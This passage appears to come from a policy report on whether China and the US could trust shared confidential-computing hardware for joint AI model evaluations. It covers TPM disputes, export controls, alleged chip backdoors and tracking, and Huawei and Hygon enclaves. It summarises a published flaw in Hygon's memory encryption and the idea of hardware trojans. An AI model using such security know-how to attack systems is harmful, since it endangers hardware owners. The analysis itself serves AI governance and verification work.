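Microsoft staff said, in an answer relayed in the blog post *INFO* (kurtsh, 2019), that the Chinese government had not approved TPM 1.2 but had approved TPM 2.0 since 2015, and that NationZ could supply a compatible chip. Microsoft used that chip only in its Surface computers for China.

China approved a specification that a Chinese company could implement with Chinese algorithms, while Microsoft's customers elsewhere got a different chip. This is the closest the TPM has come to a successful compromise, but it did not produce a chip that both countries relied on. The arrangement works for office computers because each buyer has to trust only the chip in their own machine, whereas the Chinese laboratory and the US institute have to trust the same chip in a shared enclave.

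It is also hard to tell which concession mattered more, the choice of algorithms or the prospect of a domestic supplier, because both came at the same time. China might have rejected a foreign chip that offered only the algorithms.

### What China restricts today

Lenovo's manual for one of its servers, *TPM adapter replacement (for Chinese Mainland only)*, states that customers in mainland China cannot use an integrated TPM but can install an adapter card with either a TCM or a TPM. The common claim that China bans TPMs is therefore too strong. However, the manual doesn't show that China accepts foreign-made TPMs, because Lenovo does not name the chip's maker, which could be the Chinese company NationZ.

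Chinese law has become looser for ordinary users. In September 2017 the State Council abolished the approvals that foreign-owned companies needed to use foreign cryptography, according to the Chinese lawyers Fu, Zhou and Tan. That December, the State Cryptography Administration (2017) repealed its rules on selling and using such products, including a separate set for foreigners.

A new law then replaced most general approvals with lists of controlled products. Article 28 of the *Cryptography Law of the People's Republic of China* (2019), in China Daily's English text, requires import licences for encryption products that concern national security or the public interest. The resulting list, which KPMG (2021) summarises, covers imports of encrypted telephones, cipher machines and some network devices, but it controls security chips only as exports. China Justice Observer's *China to Regulate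 Commercial Cryptography* (2023) explains that mass-market consumer products are exempt. A company in Shanghai that imports an ordinary laptop with a foreign TPM therefore probably needs no licence for the chip.

The rules are stricter for power grids, banks and other critical infrastructure. Their operators must submit purchases that may affect national security for government review. Since August 2025, they have also had to follow the State Cryptography Administration's *Provisions on Commercial Cryptography in Critical Information Infrastructure* (2025). Fu, Zhou and Tan warn that foreign products may fail the checks required for critical infrastructure and other systems graded level three or above, because the products' algorithms don't meet Chinese standards.

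These rules cover commercial cryptography, which by definition protects information that is not a state secret. A treaty enclave could face stricter requirements. If China classified a laboratory's weights as a state secret, the law would require one of two higher grades of cryptography, which come from separate suppliers that disclose little publicly. No confidential GPU on sale is likely to qualify, so Beijing would have to make an exception for the enclave.

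China has made exceptions under pressure. A draft standard for printers, scanners and other office devices would have required the TCM in medium- and high-security models. Foreign makers objected in 2023 that replacing the TPM would cost too much, and SESEC reports that the final version, released in September 2024, made the TCM optional. The authorities also deleted a clause requiring that political or diplomatic disputes not interrupt the supply of third-party technology. Printers matter far less than model weights, but the clause shows that Chinese officials fear foreign suppliers might be ordered to stop supplying them, even if the products are trustworthy.

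### Intel and AMD in government computers

China has been less willing to accept foreign main processors. In late 2023 it published the results of a "safety and reliability" evaluation of processors, operating systems and databases for government use. Every product listed was Chinese, according to *China bans Intel and AMD chips from government kit* (2024).

China published a list of products that had passed its evaluation, so the headline slightly overstates the evidence. Intel and AMD may have failed the evaluation or never entered it. Either way, officials who must buy from the list cannot buy Intel or AMD processors.

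Even if China accepted the Nvidia hardware in a shared enclave, the main processor would still come from Intel or AMD, which are missing from China's own list. The Financial Times, quoted in the same article, describes the list as part of a national strategy of technological self-reliance in the military, government and state sectors. The list is therefore poor evidence of how Chinese engineers rate the chips' security, because a government pursuing self-reliance would leave Intel and AMD off it even if it had found nothing wrong with them.

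### Germany's demand for an owner in control

Germany's objections are easier to separate from industrial policy, since a German company, Infineon, made TPMs. In a November 2012 position paper on trusted computing, the interior ministry wrote that "device owners must be in complete control" of their security systems, as quoted by the FSFE (2012), a free-software campaign group. Owners could delegate this control only by informed consent. The ministry also required the chip to be off when the device arrived and the owner to be able to switch it off again later (mkerrisk, 2012, *German government issues white paper on secure boot*).

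Microsoft wanted TPM 2.0 on by default in Windows 8 computers, because most people never change default settings and would otherwise go without its protection. In August 2013, two months after Snowden's first disclosures, the newspaper site Zeit Online reported that internal documents from Germany's economics ministry described this form of trusted computing as unacceptable for the federal administration and operators of critical infrastructure. The article also quoted Rüdiger Weis, a Berlin professor, who called the chip a dream for the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency.

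The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) answered the next day that using Windows 8 with TPM 2.0 involved "a loss of control over the operating system and the hardware used", as translated in Redmondmag. According to Reuters (2013), the BSI also warned that third parties could use the new mechanisms for sabotage, and said it was working with the Trusted Computing Group and software makers on a solution.

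Much of the press turned this into a warning to the public against Windows 8. The BSI said it was giving no such warning and that its concerns applied to certain uses, according to the German magazine GameStar. Microsoft later went to court over the Zeit Online article and got its text changed. *Germany Has Its Own Snowden?* (Trent, 2013) treats the BSI's statement as a correction of the story, which is only partly right, because the BSI denied having warned the public but confirmed the concern about control.

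Microsoft replied that computer makers could ship machines with the TPM switched off, and that users could clear the chip and hand it to another operating system. DIN, Germany's national standards body, still asked in October 2014 for TPM 2.0 to be withdrawn as a proposed international standard (DIN, 2014). It complained that the chip was on by default, that the owner could not switch it off completely, and that firmware or the operating system could override some of the owner's keys. It warned that German government computers might therefore come under "alien control".

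DIN had no objection in principle to a chip designed largely by American companies. It said the 2009 version of the standard met the government's requirements and wanted it maintained. To fix the new standard, it suggested a version of the specification that guaranteed the owner's control, with independent laboratories certifying products against it.

The standard passed eight months later. Germany is not among the countries that approved it, but it may have voted against it, abstained or not voted.

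### What German offices did next

There is no public record of a German ban on buying computers with TPM 2.0. The federal administration kept using Windows, and a study for the interior ministry, mentioned in a later BSI statement to parliament, found that the administration was highly dependent on Microsoft. Windows 11 requires TPM 2.0, and heise's *BSI warns* (2025) reports that the BSI urged users to move quickly to Windows 11 or another supported system when support for Windows 10 was about to end in 2025.

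The worry about control persisted. BSI's *SiSyPHuS Win10*, a study of how Windows 10 uses the TPM, found that Windows would not trust a chip whose ownership another operating system had taken, and that Windows gave users no way to enter the owner's password by hand. Microsoft's 2013 assurance that users could switch between systems was therefore true only within limits.

Germany seems to have accepted TPM 2.0 because leaving Windows would have been expensive. Neither Microsoft nor the Trusted Computing Group appears to have made a concession that settled the dispute, and the Windows 11 requirement was even further from the position paper's requests. Individual offices may have switched their chips off or chosen other systems for sensitive work, so Germany's acceptance at the national level doesn't show how far the most cautious users trusted the chip.

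### Different reasons for distrust

| Reason | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Control of keys | Regulators could demand access to keys in sensitive systems | Firmware or the operating system could override some of the owner's keys |
| Choice of algorithms | Chinese algorithms required in sensitive systems | Complaint that TPM 2.0 set no minimum key length |
| Power to switch the chip off | Not a prominent demand | A central demand |
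| Industrial policy | A strong motive, especially before 2013 | Little sign of one |

Algorithms are the easiest of these to concede. A vendor could add SM2 signatures to a confidential GPU alongside its usual ones, and a Chinese delegation would probably ask for them. But the signatures would do little about the main danger, because an American company that held the SM2 keys could misuse them just as easily. SM2 also relies on elliptic curves, as ECDSA does, so one mathematical advance could weaken both.

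The German demand for complete owner control is harder to apply to AI evaluations, because an enclave works only if the machine's owner lacks such control. If China hosted the server and could override its keys, the US institute could not trust the attestation report. The two states would have to jointly hold the owner's powers and the vendor's power to approve firmware. An off switch is simpler, because each state could safely have one.

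### From office computers to a treaty facility

Placing a few foreign chips in a treaty facility would probably be easier than China's refusals suggest. Government purchasing covers millions of machines, so a rule favouring domestic chips builds up Chinese industry. Eight GPUs in a guarded room would not noticeably reduce Chinese chip makers' sales. If China's leaders wanted the treaty, they could also exempt the room from purchasing rules, just as China softened its rules on encryption, Wi-Fi and printers when trade was at stake.

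Germany's acceptance of foreign TPMs is a weak precedent because Germany is a US ally and had few practical alternatives to Windows, whereas China could refuse a joint evaluation and keep using its models. An attacker would also have a clearer target in a treaty enclave. A hidden function in every TPM would slightly endanger a great many computers, and using it would risk exposing it. In an enclave, one successful use could yield the weights of a frontier model, which might well be worth that risk.

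Neither case required a state to place its most valuable secret in a rival's chip, so the purchasing record does not show whether China would do so. It is a better guide to what Chinese negotiators would ask for first: their own algorithms, access to source code, a Chinese supplier for at least part of the machine, and some protection against an American order to cut off support. American vendors have opposed the demand for source code since 1999, when they feared that China would use it to copy their products.

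## American AI chips in China: export controls and Chinese distrust

The US and Chinese governments both restrict the sale of American AI chips in China, so Chinese negotiators may never get as far as asking for source code. The US Commerce Department decides which AI chips American companies may sell to China, mainly to keep computing power from China's armed forces and leading AI developers. China's government then decides which of those chips may enter the country, and its agencies have warned that American chips could contain backdoors. A shared enclave in China built from Nvidia hardware would need permission from both governments.

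### Which chips may leave the United States

US export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP). TPP is roughly the chip's speed in trillions of calculations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H200 performs nearly 1,000 trillion 16-bit calculations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800.

Until January 2026, applications to export such a chip to China faced a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. It gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Nvidia's B200, the Blackwell chip in the eight-GPU server that Asad and Grunseid tested, exceeds both limits, so it still faces a presumption of denial.

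The export limits concern speed and memory, so they give Nvidia no legal reason to remove confidential computing. The H200 sold to China is the same product Nvidia sells elsewhere, with the same confidential mode as the H100. The H20, a slower chip of the same generation that Nvidia made for China, probably kept the mode too, and a buyer could check by requesting an attestation report from the chip. But the January rule caps a product's shipments to China at half the number shipped to US customers, which would allow few or no H20s because the chip has few or no US customers. The Commerce Department had licensed H20s separately in 2025. AMD's TEEs are best established in its EPYC CPUs rather than its AI chips, so the H200 is the most likely lawful choice for an enclave in China.

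Eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes of memory, about three-quarters as much as the B200 server and enough for a model of several hundred billion parameters. But they would protect the model less well, because Nvidia's confidential-computing set-up leaves NVLink traffic between GPUs unencrypted on eight-GPU servers of the H200's generation. Blackwell, the B200's generation, added that encryption. Tapping such fast links would be difficult, but a US laboratory whose weights were running in China would want the stronger protection, and US export rules keep Blackwell chips out of China.

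The January rule covers only exports from the United States, so H200s that TSMC makes in Taiwan must first enter the US. An independent laboratory headquartered in the US then tests a sample to confirm that the chips match the application. The applicant must also describe the buyer's physical security and list any remote users in China. This delivery route is close to the worst possible for a Chinese institute worried about hardware trojans, because the rival government learns who is getting the chips and has them on its own soil before they ship. Chinese inspectors would have to escort the chips from the Taiwanese factory to rule out tampering on the way.

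### What has reached China

In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records of the AI chip exports to China that the Commerce Department had approved. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips and that the department approved about 880,000, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026, and the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, a US commerce official, told Congress in July that only a very small quantity had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

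By then, much of the delay was on the Chinese side. The first H200s entered the mainland in August, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). By November several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so those chips had apparently already met US export requirements and were awaiting Beijing's approval.

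Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive at the time, said on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, but gave no reason. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That is too little to have paid for 600,000 H200s, since it comes to $4,000 each, so either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the stock in Hong Kong as sales or the estimate is too high.

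A shared enclave would need far fewer chips than one company's 10,000 H200s, which would fill 1,250 eight-GPU servers. But moving eight H200s from Tencent to a treaty facility would count as a transfer within China, and the January rule keeps the presumption of denial for such transfers. Neither state has monitored these chips since they left the factory.

### Whether a joint enclave would need a licence

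On 19 November 2026 another US rule came into force, this time aimed at Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. The Commerce Department's stated purpose, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop companies from getting round the limits on physical shipments by computing remotely. (Under a recent executive order, the department writes "super intelligence" where it used to write "artificial intelligence".)

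Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that gives an organisation with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China "direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power". The requirement covers data centres in any country and also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers later.

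"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP at one data centre or across several linked ones, as explained in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An earlier rule, since rescinded, used the same unit, and Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equated its quota of 790 million TPP with about 50,000 high-end GPUs. At that rate the new threshold is about 760 GPUs. Eight H200s come to

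8 × 15,800 = 126,400 TPP

or about 1 per cent of the threshold. Eight B200s would still be under 3 per cent.

The new requirement would therefore not cover a small enclave in its own building. Other requirements might, depending on where the machine is and who owns it. The table applies the two rules to some likely arrangements.

| Site | Owner of the machine | Chips | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
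| China | Chinese institute | H200, shipped from the US | Needed; case-by-case review |
| China | Chinese institute | B200 | Needed; presumption of denial |
| Switzerland | Chinese institute | H200 or B200 | Needed; presumption of denial |
| Switzerland | Swiss body | H200 or B200 | Probably not needed below the threshold |
| Singapore | Singaporean body | H200 or B200 | Needed, because of the destination |
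| Singapore | US company | H200 or B200 | Probably not needed below the threshold, if the exporter reports the shipment |

Whether a chip purchase needs a US export licence depends partly on who will own the chips. A Swiss body could probably buy eight B200s and let a Chinese institute use them without any licence, but if the institute tried to buy the same machine for the same room, it would face a presumption of denial. Guidance from June 2026, summarised in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, confirms that a licence is required if the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in China.

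A body that the two states own jointly fits neither description. The rules are written for an entity with one headquarters and one ultimate parent. Under the November rule, exporters must also check for any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. The planners would be wise to get the Commerce Department's answer in writing before ordering anything.

Singapore's AI Safety Institute has already run an evaluation in an enclave, which makes the country look like a natural host. But the November rule lists Singapore, along with Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, as a place with a higher than normal risk that chips will be diverted to unauthorised users. An American-owned machine in Singapore would not need the licence, but that exemption does not help a treaty that needs a neutral owner.

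Joint inspection may be harder to license than the chips themselves. Chinese inspectors would want source code and design files, and US export controls cover the chips' associated software and technology as well as the hardware. Exporting the weights of a US model is less restricted. The rescinded framework had controlled exports of some advanced models' weights, but the November rule formally removed that control. Other export and sanctions law could still apply to particular recipients.

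Export controls would not stop a US government that wanted the treaty. American export law already has an exception for equipment used by international nuclear safeguards inspectors, and the Commerce Department could write a similar one for a treaty enclave. The department issued the January rule without a public comment period, and the rule took effect the day it was published. It could withdraw an exception just as fast, so Chinese negotiators would probably want a stock of spare chips and parts on site before they handed over any weights.

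Private companies may be more cautious than the law requires. Nvidia warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits under the new rule (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). A commercial data centre might refuse to host an enclave even if it used only 1 per cent of the permitted computing power, especially if other Chinese customers' use already counted towards the same total.

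### Smuggled chips and attestation

Chinese organisations have obtained chips that export controls were meant to keep from them, sometimes legally. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* that US officials feared Chinese companies had lawfully bought Blackwell servers through subsidiaries in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. The rules already required a licence, but the US had not consistently enforced that requirement when the buyer's parent company was Chinese.

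A smuggled GPU still has its factory key and Nvidia's certificate, so its attestation report should pass the usual checks. But if Nvidia identified the chip as smuggled, it could revoke the certificate. Nvidia has said that it services and supports only authorised products, so the owner might also have trouble getting firmware fixes for known flaws.

Smuggled chips would be of little use in a shared enclave, because the US would have no reason to trust a chip that unknown parties had handled. They would be more useful to a Chinese agency that wants a Blackwell server to practise attacks on, and export controls are unlikely to stop a determined state from getting one.

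Untraceable purchases have one advantage for China, which is protection against targeted tampering. If neither Nvidia nor the US government knows where a chip is going, neither can modify that particular chip for its destination. A licensed shipment to a named recipient lacks this protection.

### The backdoor dispute

On 21 July 2025 China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency, warned the public about backdoors in foreign chips, smart devices and software that could let outsiders take control of them, according to Trivium China's *State security warns of "backdoors" in foreign tech products* (2025). Ten days later the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips and said American AI experts had described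 Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature.

Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August that backdoors would help hackers, because anyone who discovered one could use it.

The regulator has not published a technical finding that others could test, and Nvidia's denial is weak evidence because a company under a secret order would have to say the same. Reber's argument is good for products that Nvidia sells everywhere, since a backdoor in the H200 would also endanger American customers. It is weaker for the H20, which was made for China, because a hidden function in that chip would put few others at risk and the vendor would know that nearly every buyer was Chinese.

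FDD's *Signaling Confidence in Its Domestic Industry, China Bans Foreign AI Chips* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the same regulator ordered large internet companies to stop buying Nvidia processors, citing concern about their vulnerability. On 5 November Beijing barred foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres. Projects less than 30 per cent complete could not acquire any, while those further along might keep what they had, case by case. A new enclave funded by the Chinese government would fall under the stricter rule, so it would need an exemption from Beijing as well as a licence from Washington.

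### Tracking

The regulator's reference to US lawmakers was accurate. In May 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, announced plans for a bill that would make exported AI chips report their location and lay the groundwork for chips that do not start up without a valid licence. The Chip Security Act, introduced that month, would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location.

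One common proposal uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a fresh random number and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so a reply that takes t milliseconds puts the chip within

d ≤ 200 × t / 2 kilometres

of the server. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is no more than 1,000 kilometres away and cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's key and answers from Malaysia while the chip works in China.

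The signed reply is a simple form of attestation, so the feature that would let a Chinese institute trust an enclave also makes it harder for a Chinese company to hide where its chips are. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location-checking software that relied on its GPUs' confidential computing features and on timing. Customers could choose whether to install it.

The dispute over what Nvidia can do resurfaced in November 2026. According to the Israeli news site ynet, Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia had admitted in private that it could install a tracking system in its advanced chips. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the proposed requirements unworkable. The introduction to ynet's article goes further than the article itself, claiming Nvidia admitted that it can already track its chips. The ability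 to install a tracking system is consistent with the optional software that Reuters described. Proof that Nvidia can already track chips whose owners have installed nothing would badly damage its credibility in China.

Given its aims, the United States has a strong case for tracking chips. An export licence allows a particular buyer to use a chip in a particular place, but after delivery the government has to rely on paperwork and occasional visits to check compliance. The Bureau of Industry and Security fears that advanced computing could help China develop weapons of mass destruction and conduct cyber-espionage. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, welcomed the November rule because it would close "dangerous export control loopholes".

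Location tracking would catch a server that a buyer ordered for Malaysia and then sent to Shenzhen, but it would not have caught the subsidiaries that bought Blackwell servers and used them where they said they would. Without evidence of where chips are, the Commerce Department has put licence requirements on whole countries, which burdens honest buyers in Singapore or Brazil. Checking a chip's approximate region does not require access to the customer's data or a way to turn the chip off. It could also support an AI treaty, because inspectors who know where the chips are have a better chance of finding undeclared data centres.

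Beijing's objection is stronger against remote shutdown than against location reports. A treaty machine's location would not be secret, and joint guards who controlled its cables could stop it from reporting anything. But if a chip needed a new American licence to start, Washington could halt any test. Even a harmless tracking function would add closed firmware that Chinese inspectors would have to trust and that a later update could expand. The US could offer to supply treaty chips without tracking. This would barely weaken enforcement, since American guards would be standing beside the chips.

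### Distrust, industrial policy and bargaining

Several features of China's restrictions fit industrial policy better than fear of backdoors. A backdoor is as dangerous in a half-built data centre as in one that is a tenth built, so the 30 per cent rule looks like a way to avoid wasting money already spent. The ban covers all foreign AI chips, not only American ones. FDD, a hawkish US think tank, reads the ban as a sign of confidence in China's domestic industry. Reuters attributes the limits on H200 imports to a wish to depend less on US technology.

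China's treatment of American chips abroad also suggests that its restrictions have more to do with protecting its chipmakers than with fear of spying. James reports that most of each company's US-licensed allowance must stay outside the mainland. Keeping H200s abroad reserves the domestic market for Chinese chips, but it would hardly make Chinese data safer if the chips leaked secrets. When Washington moved to restrict remote access in November 2026, China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Beijing would have less reason to defend its companies' access if it thought the chips were spying on them, although it might still object to the rule on principle.

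Some of China's moves look more like bargaining or retaliation. The Financial Times reported that Chinese officials turned against the H20 after the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the aim was to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology. In September 2025, while trade negotiators from the two countries were meeting in Madrid, China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken competition law. The November ban fits this explanation less well because it came days after Xi Jinping and Donald Trump had met and agreed to a truce, when China would normally have given up a measure it was using as leverage.

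Distrust is probably still part of the explanation. China was restricting foreign security chips long before it had AI accelerators to sell, and Foster's proposal gave it a specific, public reason to worry about shutdown. State-funded data centres, which probably hold more sensitive data, face a total ban on new purchases, while some private companies have received H200s. A cautious security service would recommend treating them differently in this way, though the government also finds it easier to give orders to organisations it funds. The motives can coexist, since an official who wants to help Chinese chip makers also has reason to take a security warning seriously.

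China's future behaviour could help show which motive is behind its limits on Nvidia chips. If China mainly fears backdoors, it will probably publish a flaw that others can reproduce, or relax the limits when Nvidia offers source code and chips without tracking. It will probably also restrict chips for handling bank records more tightly than chips for video games, regardless of what Chinese factories can supply. If industrial policy is the main motive, the limits should loosen when domestic chips are scarce and tighten when they are plentiful, and technical assurances should have very little effect. If China is using the limits to bargain, they should change in response to tariffs and summits.

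An offer to build one small enclave would be a better test of Chinese distrust than any of these. Industrial policy would give Beijing little reason to refuse eight jointly guarded H200s. If it refused them for an evaluation of a model with public weights but accepted the same evaluation on other hardware, the most natural explanation would be distrust of the American chips. Acceptance would be weaker evidence of trust, because a backdoor could not be used to steal a model that anyone can already download.

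## Chinese and third-country hardware as the alternative

If Beijing refused eight Nvidia chips, it could offer Chinese hardware instead. Huawei has TEEs for both its server processors and its AI accelerators, so an enclave no longer has to contain an American chip. The American side would then worry about the vendor.

### Huawei's Ascend accelerators

Huawei's Ascend accelerators, which it calls neural processing units (NPUs), do the same job as Nvidia's GPUs. Huawei researchers in Zurich worked with ETH Zurich on an early confidential-computing design for these chips, *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024). They built a prototype on the Ascend 910A, a chip from 2019. A later version, *GUARDAIN*, added support for training.

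The design suits a treaty because it assumes that the model's owner and the data's owner distrust each other, and that neither trusts whoever runs the server. Each owner sends encrypted files to the NPU over a separate secure channel. Before decrypting the files, the NPU blocks the host computer's access to the memory that the NPU will use. It then checks that nobody has added or changed any steps in the model's computation, runs the model, encrypts the results and restores the host's access. This process slowed an 8-billion-parameter model by 0.03 per cent.

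Nvidia's system also needs a TEE in an Intel or AMD processor, whereas Dhar and colleagues trust only the NPU. Their design has the advantage that the weights never appear unencrypted in the server's main memory, where the interposer attacks read them. The researchers expect the design to work on other companies' accelerators. But they built the prototype on a chip with 32 gigabytes of memory, used models of up to 13 billion parameters, and excluded side-channel attacks. For a treaty test, the program that grades the answers would also have to run on the NPU.

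By September 2025 Huawei was presenting an "NPU TEE" as part of its Ascend platform. According to its security white paper (Huawei, 2025), the NPU TEE isolates the accelerator's memory, wipes it between users and reports which firmware is running. Huawei pairs it with a TEE in its own Kunpeng processors. The white paper lists confidential computing across a whole cluster as future work, so the platform might not yet protect a model too large for one server.

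The root of trust is a secret that Huawei fuses into the chip, so Huawei has much the same power over an Ascend enclave as Nvidia has over an H100. Huawei says its boot and security firmware has passed Common Criteria evaluation, an international scheme in which a licensed laboratory tests a product against its maker's stated security claims. This is some evidence of security, but the evaluation covers only part of the system. No outside team appears to have published an attack on the NPU TEE or an audit of it.

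### Hygon's encrypted virtual machines

Hygon, a Chinese chip maker, has sold processors with a TEE for longer. Its first server processors used a design licensed from AMD, and its TEE technology, CSV, encrypts whole virtual machines, as AMD's SEV does. Jiang's *HYGON Secure Virtualization* describes three generations of CSV. The first encrypts a virtual machine's memory, the second also encrypts the contents of its processor registers, and the third adds circuits that block all outside access to its private memory. A Linux community guide from OpenAnolis lists CSV alongside Intel's and AMD's products.

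Hygon controls the keys used to verify its reports. The company's software library, *csv-rs 0.1.0*, takes its root certificate from Hygon's server, and that root certifies the signing key below it. A US institute checking a Hygon report would therefore depend on Hygon as completely as a Chinese laboratory checking an Intel report depends on Intel.

Peng, Li and Zhang (2025), in *Shadows in Cipher Spaces*, published what they call the first comprehensive analysis of CSV's memory encryption. They work at a university in Shenzhen, so they are outsiders to Hygon but not to China. Intel's scheme mixes each 16-byte piece of data with its own address. Hygon's uses one value for a whole 64-byte block:

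C = E(K, b, P)

Here b identifies the block, and K and P are the key and the data, as in Intel's scheme. Four neighbouring pieces share the same b, so identical pieces in a block are still identical after encryption. An attacker can also copy one encrypted piece over another, and the processor will decrypt it without raising an error. The researchers used these weaknesses to get past the password check of a remote-login program and to reconstruct data used in machine learning.

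Peng and colleagues confirm in the notes accompanying their code that the flaw affects all three generations. In the third generation, the isolation circuits should keep other software out, so an attacker would probably need physical access to the memory, which a state hosting the enclave would have.

This result should also make an American evaluator wary of treating the short list of known flaws in Huawei's Ascend chips as evidence that they are secure. Researchers in many countries have spent years attacking Intel and AMD processors. The first team to examine Hygon's encryption closely found a basic mistake, and nobody knows what a similar effort would find in Ascend.

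### Arm servers and academic designs

Huawei's Kunpeng processors use an architecture from Arm, a British company controlled by Japan's SoftBank. Arm has designed a TEE for servers, the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). Older Kunpeng chips lack the circuits for CCA, so Huawei reproduced its main features with an earlier Arm security technology. Huawei's documentation for the newer Kunpeng 950 describes CCA virtual machines that can attest themselves and bring an attached device, such as an accelerator, inside the protected area. Huawei itself makes the chip and its root key.

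Chinese universities have published designs that go further. Feng, Feng and colleagues (2024) designed a TEE for NPUs built into a larger processor, based on Penglai, a research enclave for chips that use the open RISC-V instruction set. In *SecNPU*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed an NPU TEE that works with any main processor and tested it in a simulator. Outside China, *CoVE* (2023) described a design for confidential virtual machines on RISC-V servers, with working open-source code. None of these is a chip that two governments could buy, and whoever manufactured one would install its first keys.

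| Hardware | Stage | Holder of the master key | Published outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910A design by Dhar and colleagues | Prototype | Huawei | None known |
| Ascend NPU TEE | Platform feature | Huawei | Common Criteria certificates for some firmware, according to Huawei |
| Hygon CSV | Product | Hygon | Flaw found in all three generations |
| Kunpeng 950 with CCA | Product | Huawei | None known |
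| SecNPU | Simulation | Nobody yet | None known |
| CoVE | Open-source proof of concept | Nobody yet | None known |

China has begun to standardise the testing of AI chips. T/CSAC 024—2025, an association standard for data-centre AI chips, sets requirements for hardware, firmware, key storage and other areas, and gives a test method for each. A US institute might accept the methods, but it would want its own staff to run the tests.

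### What American law would allow

US law makes it hard for a federal agency to buy Huawei's AI hardware. Section 889 of the defence authorisation act for 2019 bars agencies from obtaining systems in which Huawei telecommunications equipment is a substantial or essential component, though it is debatable whether an AI server counts as telecommunications equipment. Section 5949 of the act for 2023 applies more clearly. From December 2027 it will restrict federal purchases of electronics containing chips from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, or the memory maker CXMT. Both companies supply Huawei's current accelerators.

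These rules cover purchases, so a treaty could avoid them by having China own the machine. In the running case, the US institute would send its questions to a Chinese server without buying it. But classified questions could go only on a system that an American official had approved for classified information, and no official is likely to approve a Huawei server without orders from the country's leaders.

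In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D chips anywhere in the world risked breaking US export controls, because Huawei had probably used American technology without a licence to design or make them. The same reasoning could apply to newer Ascends. The department said it did not intend to act against people who obtained a chip only to analyse it, so an American inspector could take an Ascend 910C apart with little legal risk. An American laboratory that ran its model on one would be taking a greater risk.

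A president who wanted the treaty could probably overcome these obstacles. The Director of National Intelligence can waive section 889 in the interests of national security, and the Commerce Department can license what it otherwise forbids. But Congress might object, and it could block a treaty that needed its approval.

Neither the American rules nor China's warnings about Nvidia prove that a backdoor exists. Britain has come closest to checking Chinese hardware for one. From 2010 Huawei paid for a centre near Oxford where staff with British security clearance examined its telecommunications products, and British intelligence officials oversaw the work. In 2019 the oversight board reported serious defects and said it could give only limited assurance. One difficulty was confirming that the software in use came from the source code the centre had read. Officials did not blame the defects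 on the Chinese state. Britain still decided in 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks, after US sanctions threatened to force the company to switch to chips the centre had never studied.

That centre had nine years, a cooperative vendor and access to source code, and still could not give a clean verdict. An American team examining an Ascend server for a treaty would need at least as much access, and might be unable to tell accidental defects from deliberate ones.

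### Slower chips are fast enough for a test

Huawei is far behind Nvidia in both speed and output. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million chips, and that Huawei's will together provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's. Huawei's 950DT, due at the end of the year, performs about a quadrillion 8-bit calculations a second, roughly half as many as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. Nvidia's B300 has 6.75 times the 950DT's rated speed at the 4-bit precision that many models now use.

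These are serious handicaps for training a frontier model, but an evaluation uses far less computing. A test that took a day on eight B300s would take about a week on eight 950DTs if calculation speed were the limit. When a model writes long answers, the limit is often how fast the chip can read its memory. The B300 is only twice as fast at that, so the same test would take two days on the 950DTs. Huawei's weaker software would add some delay.

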